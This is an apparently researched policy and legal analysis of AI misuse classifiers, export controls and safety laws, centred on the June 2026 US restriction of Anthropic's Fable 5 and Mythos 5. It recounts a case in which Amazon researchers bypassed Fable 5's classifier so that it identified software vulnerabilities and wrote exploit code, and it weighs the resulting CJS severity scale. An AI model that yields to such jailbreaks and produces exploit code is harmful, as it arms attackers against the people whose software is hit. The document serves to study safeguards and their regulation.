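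Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS would need more authority to regulate remote access. But when the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) announced a Senate version, it said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access. That could mean that BIS lacks the power, or that it has an implied power which Congress wants to confirm. The bill would cover access to an item such as a model, but would probably not settle when a model's answer is controlled technology.

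BIS issued its own remote-access rule in November 2026, but it says the rule covers advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). Wiley says the rule narrows the old cloud opinions without entirely overturning them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also removes the entry for AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, from the list of controlled items. That entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government said four months later it would not enforce. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out, dropping the Diffusion Rule left the legal authority behind it intact, so BIS could write another control on models.

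None of these changes addresses how a developer should handle an answer that contains export-controlled information. When Just Security published its article, neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, and a rule about chips doesn't cover them.

Requiring licences for answers might also conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the amendment likely protects text generated by language models, and that restricting API access would be a prior restraint (a government restriction on speech before it happens). American courts view prior restraints with particular suspicion. A developer could therefore challenge a licensing rule even if the EAR's definitions covered its model's answers.

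### Why a classifier can't settle the question

Even if a classifier correctly recognised every answer that contained controlled technology, the developer wouldn't know which ones it could lawfully send, because that also depends on who receives them. Just Security illustrates this with three recipients of the same information, and the table adds an American for comparison.

| Recipient | Possible result |
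|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | Not a deemed export |
| Canadian citizen in Canada | May need no licence |
| South African citizen in the United States | May be a deemed export |
| Russian citizen in Russia | May be prohibited entirely |

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know the user's location and nationality, which the text of the answer doesn't reveal and users can lie about. The two regimes also determine nationality differently. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR look to a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR considers every country where the person holds or has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. A release to someone who gave up Chinese citizenship and became Canadian would be an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under ITAR.

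The identity checks banks use would supply only part of the information needed to apply export control law. A passport check would usually show one current citizenship, but not whether the user had held another or was travelling in Russia that week. End use also matters, because a transfer that needs no licence for a vaccine plant may need one for a weapons programme.

Misuse classifiers and export lists also cover different content. The EAR and ITAR together cover large parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and emerging technology. Answering a question about making semiconductors could require controlled technology, even if the question doesn't resemble a request for a weapon or a cyberattack. A classifier with perfect recall on the developer's misuse policy might still let that answer through. It might also block a dangerous chemistry procedure from a public textbook, which the EAR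 could treat as published and so not control. Recall measured against a misuse policy is therefore weak evidence of compliance with export law.

A developer could train another classifier on the export lists. Deciding which entry covers an item, a task called commodity classification, can take an expert hours. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports promising but preliminary results from language models on this task. The institute wants more tests with realistic inputs and a wider variety of items before drawing firmer conclusions. The developer would have to combine even an accurate system with reliable information about the user and a search for earlier publications.

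Blocking everything that might be controlled would avoid many of these problems but also stop much lawful research and engineering. Just Security therefore argues that a zero-failure standard is probably unachievable, and that agencies should hold safeguards for the most sensitive technology to a higher standard than those for broad dual-use categories. Civil liability is currently strict, so this would require a change in the rules.

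### When testing the safeguard is an export

Export law can also make it harder to measure how well safeguards work. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, specialists have to prompt it for dangerous information and share what they find. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a British expert who reads controlled test results in San Francisco may receive a deemed export, even if everyone involved is trying to make the model safer.

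Under the EAR, certain biological technologies need no licence for export to the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperates against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Another exception covers some sharing with foreign government agencies that work on counterproliferation or biodefence, and it might apply to some tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. ITAR is stricter. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents, and getting a first authorisation can take a month or more, while AI companies often want to finish testing in weeks.

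A company in a hurry might exclude foreign testers or test less. Its reported error rate could then look better only because its testers were less skilled. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrow exceptions for approved organisations, which would have to screen staff, keep evaluation records for government review and accept periodic audits.

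### The is-informed power

BIS can restrict an export even if the item isn't on a control list. Under its "is-informed" power, it can tell a particular company that a planned transaction risks a prohibited end use or end user and therefore needs a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS can do this orally or in writing, and that the company may not go ahead once notified. In CSET's hypothetical, a foreign company plans to send an American AI model to another organisation overseas, and BIS sees a risk that someone will use it to develop a missile. BIS could require a licence and would likely deny it.

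Each version of the power has its own legal basis. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, for example, applies where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was based partly on this provision, but the letter required a licence for foreign persons everywhere.

The power still applies only to items subject to the EAR, and it is disputable whether an AI model is one. The British barristers' chambers 3PB argues that a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If BIS has jurisdiction, it can use the power without showing that a classifier let a controlled answer through. A low error rate might persuade officials that the risk is acceptable, but the provision contains no maximum error rate.

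An is-informed notice also applies only to the company that receives it, so a competitor with a weaker safeguard may be free to continue. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models with specified technical features into 0Y521, a temporary category on its public control list. Every developer could then check its models against the same criteria.

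## What happened when the US government restricted a model over its safeguards?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its is-informed power against an AI model already on the market. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a model. The dispute began over a way to bypass a misuse classifier, so it is the closest thing yet to an official decision on whether such a safeguard is good enough, but officials published very little of their reasoning.

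### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports the administration's side, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a reluctant last resort after the company refused. According to Bove, Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests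 to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

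Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. As a misuse filter, the suspension had perfect recall, but it also blocked every legitimate request. Those cut off included defenders in allied countries. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

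On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government therefore restored the version with fewer safeguards first, to users it had approved. At that stage, it seems to have cared more about who was using the model than about how well a classifier filtered their requests.

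Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. His letter says Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for restoring them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

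### The legal grounds and the objections to them

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department cited two sources of authority. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the "is-informed" provision on military intelligence.

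The emerging-technology ground requires the model to be "technology", which must be necessary for some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter doesn't identify that item. It is less obvious for a general-purpose model than it would be for a missile schematic, though Rozenshtein suggests that equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks might qualify.

Four members of Congress from both parties raised a procedural objection in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

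Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the restriction did not go through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. This is a reasonable defence of the military-intelligence ground, but it doesn't clearly answer the House members' objection, because they had asked about a separate procedure for emerging technologies.

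The main objection to the military-intelligence ground is that the provision concerns particular countries, while the order applied worldwide and covered civilians as well as intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has more often used is-informed letters to stop chip exports to particular customers.

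*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source news claim that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the claim is true, it would explain why the government used the military-intelligence provision, which it fits much better than the Amazon report does. It wouldn't explain why a new classifier on Fable 5 helped end the controls.

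Both grounds also assume that using a model on an American server can be an export, which BIS's old opinions on cloud software count against. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control:

- The model's weights. These never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
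- Dangerous answers. This fits the definition of technology better, but most answers aren't dangerous.
- All foreign access. The government would have to justify this as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

On Rozenshtein's reading, the quality of the classifier affects how broad a restriction the government can justify. If a filter reliably stopped dangerous answers, the government would have little reason to deny access to every foreigner. This is probably the most direct legal role anyone has yet found for a misuse classifier's error rate, but Commerce never stated what rate would have been low enough.

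Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation technology and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

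No court appears to have issued a reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and may have left the court with nothing to decide. American courts sometimes still hear such cases when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick's reservation of rights would help Legion argue that it could.

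### What did the bypass unlock?

Anthropic based its defence largely on tests of other models. It gave them the tasks in the Amazon report and found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. It concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

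The government's supporters described a much more serious jailbreak. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Mayer Brown summarises press reports that the researchers reached the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. If these accounts were right, Fable 5's safeguards had failed at their main purpose.

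Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained with more time. A small model can match Fable 5 on an easy flaw even if the same prompts would have worked on a hard one. Still, outside opinion mostly favoured the company. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and considered it defensive research. The government has published no test results that contradict this view.

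Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted the same facts. Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could use. Under an incremental-risk test, it restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something that isn't already available elsewhere. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting the model. The incremental-risk test avoids burdening American companies over abilities that attackers can get anyway. The case for the capability test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

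The choice between the incremental test and the capability test determines what counts as a false negative. Suppose a classifier lets through a request for exploit code that five free models would also write. This is a false negative under the capability test but harmless under the incremental test. A developer would need to know which test applies before it could measure its classifier's recall. Hoefer suspects that agencies will gradually favour the capability test because it is easier to administer, since the incremental test requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model can do.

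Some observers doubt that safeguards were the real reason for the export controls. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, but the suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss under a standard that applied equally to every developer.

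### The retrained classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user might still get help with the same flaw from a weaker model.

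The 99 per cent figure is a recall rate for one known attack, so a regulator can't use it to judge how the classifier performs against techniques that nobody had reported. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 had likewise stopped a known jailbreak but not new ones. Anthropic also didn't state in its announcement how many attempts the figure covers or how much the testers varied the prompts.

Anthropic also did not say how much more often the new classifier flags harmless coding requests. The company said the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work. If that is right, the fix mostly stops people from doing things Anthropic considers safe, which makes it odd to accept more false positives. An incremental-risk test would hardly have required the fix. The retraining makes more sense as a way to get the model back online.

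The strongest endorsement of the safeguards also reached the public through Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports on the models it tests.

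The endorsement is also hard to reconcile with the restriction. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", and when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI's researchers really considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, then the government either wanted even stronger ones or based its decision on something else. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's public statement that officials had approved the model "to ensure alignment across the US Government", which doesn't settle the question.

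| Question | Anthropic's account | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | A bypass that reached only routine defensive work | An evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (Kessler) |
| How good were the safeguards? | CAISI's researchers called them "extraordinarily strong" | No published assessment |
| What changed by June 30? | A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic made three commitments (Lutnick) |
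| When could controls return? | No criteria given | If circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (Lutnick) |

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic took the dispute as evidence that developers and governments need a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

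An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and techniques |
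| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the method into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | A trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

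That shortcut would probably have decided the Amazon case. If every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, the technique added nothing to what attackers already had, and the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would rate CJS-0 or close to it. The scale includes the incremental-risk test, which favours Anthropic's argument. A government that preferred the capability test would reject the first axis, and agreement on the other three wouldn't help much.

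A developer that scores its own model has an interest in finding that weaker models can match it. The developer can also choose which models to compare and how much effort to put into drawing out their capabilities. The rule against lowering a provisional score restrains the developer only after it has chosen the four numbers. Someone independent would probably have to repeat the comparison before a regulator could rely on the scale.

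Even so, the scale could be useful for deciding how quickly a developer must respond. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Outside researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

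Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in the trade publication The Stack, reported that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks. There is no public sign that the US government has adopted the scale, and its own framework for frontier models is secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials use something similar.

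### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to make such confrontations unnecessary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order gave agencies 60 days to design classified benchmarks for identifying "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency having the final say on which models qualify. The agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days.

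The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one in the order anyway, because it doesn't invoke a statute that would allow it. Export control law would allow it, at least if the Commerce Department's reading is correct, which is why the June 12 letter could compel Anthropic and the order could not.

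On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request and described this as a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

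The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order set up an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the Fable directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

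CNBC reported in July that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5. Kessler was blunter when asked in testimony whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's pathway, according to S&P Global.

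On that evidence, the critics are mostly right about the pressure, although the government has used export controls against only one developer and lifted them within three weeks. The process may not even count as licensing, because an ordinary licensing system lets a company look up the requirements, apply, and challenge a refusal. De Mooy observes that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

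### No published standard

The administration finished the framework by August 3, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Publishing the benchmarks would answer only part of the question. As the order describes them, they measure whether a model is capable enough to need review. They don't establish how well the safeguards on such a model must work. CAISI already evaluates models before release and has examined what they can do with their safeguards removed, but Hoefer argues that there is still no public rule linking its findings to particular restrictions.

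The government could adopt such a rule and still keep its testing methods secret. De Mooy points out that export regulations have long set public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a fixed time limit on reviews and release by default when time runs out. To keep a model off the market after that, officials would have to name their legal authority and give reasons.

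No US official has published a standard that Fable 5's safeguards failed on June 12 or met on June 30. The only public performance figure is the 99 per cent, which comes from Anthropic and covers one technique. Developers preparing a release can't tell from it whether 95 per cent would have been enough, which attacks they should test, or how many harmless requests they may block to reach the required rate.

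## What do AI laws and courts require of safeguards against misuse?

Congress has not set a standard for misuse safeguards either. The main laws on the most capable AI models come from the European Union, California and New York, and none specifies an error rate. The EU requires developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level and explain to a regulator how they did it. California mostly holds a developer to its own published plan, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. Courts can also judge a safeguard after it has failed, using negligence and consumer protection rules that predate AI.

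### The EU requires "acceptable" risk

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them against attack, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention classifiers or define how much mitigation is enough.

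Much of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. The code's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users.

How robust is sufficient depends largely on what risk the developer can justify as acceptable:

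1. The developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would need.
2. It estimates the risk from its own model. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It adds a safety margin for errors in the estimate, including the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.
4. It releases the model only if the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

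In the code, a "safety margin" is an allowance in a risk estimate, whereas Anthropic uses the term for the harmless requests it blocks on purpose. Suppose a developer's classifier has 95 per cent recall, but government testers can jailbreak it in six hours. The developer would have to include the jailbreak in its margin. It could still argue that the risk is acceptable, perhaps because it would ban an attacker's accounts long before the attacker could finish a dangerous project.

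The developer must put this argument in a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. The report must cover each safeguard's limits and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The duty continues after release. Under Recital 114 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a new jailbreak could make a previously adequate classifier inadequate.

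The code does little to limit false positives. A recital encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but none of the code's commitments caps how many harmless requests a classifier may block.

The code also only partly supports Anthropic's argument that the Fable 5 bypass unlocked nothing new. It exempts a model from the commitment on protection against theft if a more capable model is openly downloadable, but the commitment on misuse safeguards has no such exemption. A developer could cite rival models' abilities as evidence of low risk, but would still have to justify its safeguards.

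Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Once the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, companies that meet it will be presumed to comply, unlike those that only follow the code.

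The duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

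Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). Article 101 of the Act sets the limit at the higher figure and lets the Commission fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Commission must also take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the amount. A provider with a well-tested classifier would therefore be unlikely to owe a fine for one request that the classifier missed, unlike a bank, which OFAC could penalise for failing to stop a single prohibited payment.

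### California and New York rely on the developer's own plan

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards against them and use outsiders to test those safeguards. The law doesn't require a classifier or any other particular safeguard.

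Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A developer can owe up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

SB 53 covers less than a typical misuse policy. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the definition includes a model giving a person expert-level help. For cyberattacks, it covers attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A classifier that misses a criminal's request for ransomware code might therefore raise no issue under SB 53, but one that misses a similar request for help with a biological weapon could.

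The law also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer could rely on this exclusion if the information were in a textbook, but not if it were available only from other chatbots.

Holding companies to their own promises discourages them from making precise ones. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to 90 per cent recall on a named test set, while another commits to "appropriate safeguards". If both developers' classifiers reach 85 per cent recall on that test set, only the first developer has clearly broken its promise.

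AI companies' safety frameworks tend to be vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure what the documents commit companies to, so a company with a low score may still have good safeguards.

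Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a theoretical model of why published plans may not be enough. If regulators depend on evidence that a company controls, the company may do what is visibly required and invest too little in preventing harm. In the model, independent audits and liability for the harm itself both improve the company's incentives.

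New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because that standard concerned results, a court might have had to decide whether a classifier was good enough to meet it. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

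| Law | Main requirement | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents quickly | State attorney general, with an oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

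The New York oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces Part 504. The department's officials already know how to judge whether screening software is "reasonably designed", although the RAISE Act doesn't set that standard for AI.

### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who has to be convinced that the safeguards are good enough.

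Developers would face no binding federal safety standards under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. A developer would apparently judge its own safeguards, and the government would have to find the model dangerous to stop it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the developer would have to convince the regulator. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a classifier's failures for themselves instead of relying on the developer's figures.

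Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate part of the bill, on overriding state laws.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is with jailbreaks. If testers find a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet misused, a regulator with approval power could hold the model back until the developer fixes it. Under Anthropic's bill, the jailbreak alone would probably not prove that a catastrophe was imminent. But an approval system could keep a useful model off the market indefinitely if officials demanded proof that no jailbreak remained, which no developer can give.

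### How a court would judge a classifier for negligence

A person harmed by someone's misuse of a model could sue the developer for negligence even without an AI-specific law. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Courts can be reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, but less so if the company's own conduct created a foreseeable risk. AI developers publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models, so they would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

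A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold caught 15 more harmful requests a day and blocked 500 more harmless ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs its user $2 in lost time, the burden is $1,000 a day. Suppose one in 10,000 of those harmful requests would lead to a $1 million loss. The expected loss from the 15 requests is then $1,500 a day, more than the burden, so the developer should lower the threshold. If only one in 100,000 would, the expected loss is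 $150 a day and the higher threshold is reasonable.

Recall alone therefore can't establish whether a developer was careful. The court would also need to know how burdensome false positives are and how often a missed request leads to real harm. For catastrophes, that frequency is mostly guesswork. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one makes the expected loss $10,000 per missed request, while a one-in-a-trillion chance makes it $10. Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They usually hear about a specific precaution the defendant could have taken and decide whether a reasonable company would have taken it.

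This can favour a plaintiff even when the classifier is good. A developer might lose because it ignored a credible jailbreak report for a month, or because an update disconnected the classifier and nobody checked. TradeStation's two broken controls would count against it under a negligence standard for the same reason.

Common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tugs carried working radios then, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

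Industry custom is clearer on whether to have safeguards than on how well they must work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies prescribe extra safeguards when a model approaches dangerous capabilities, so a developer that released such a model without them would be out of line with its competitors. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A plaintiff could also use this comparison to argue that a precaution is practical because a competitor has already promised to take it.

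Causation may be harder to prove. If the attacker could have got the same exploit code from a free model, the developer can argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Anthropic made much the same incremental-risk argument about Fable 5, but here it could be a defence to a claim over a specific injury. The plaintiff must also show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the request. If the attacker used a new jailbreak that got past every classifier on the market, a better threshold might have made no difference.

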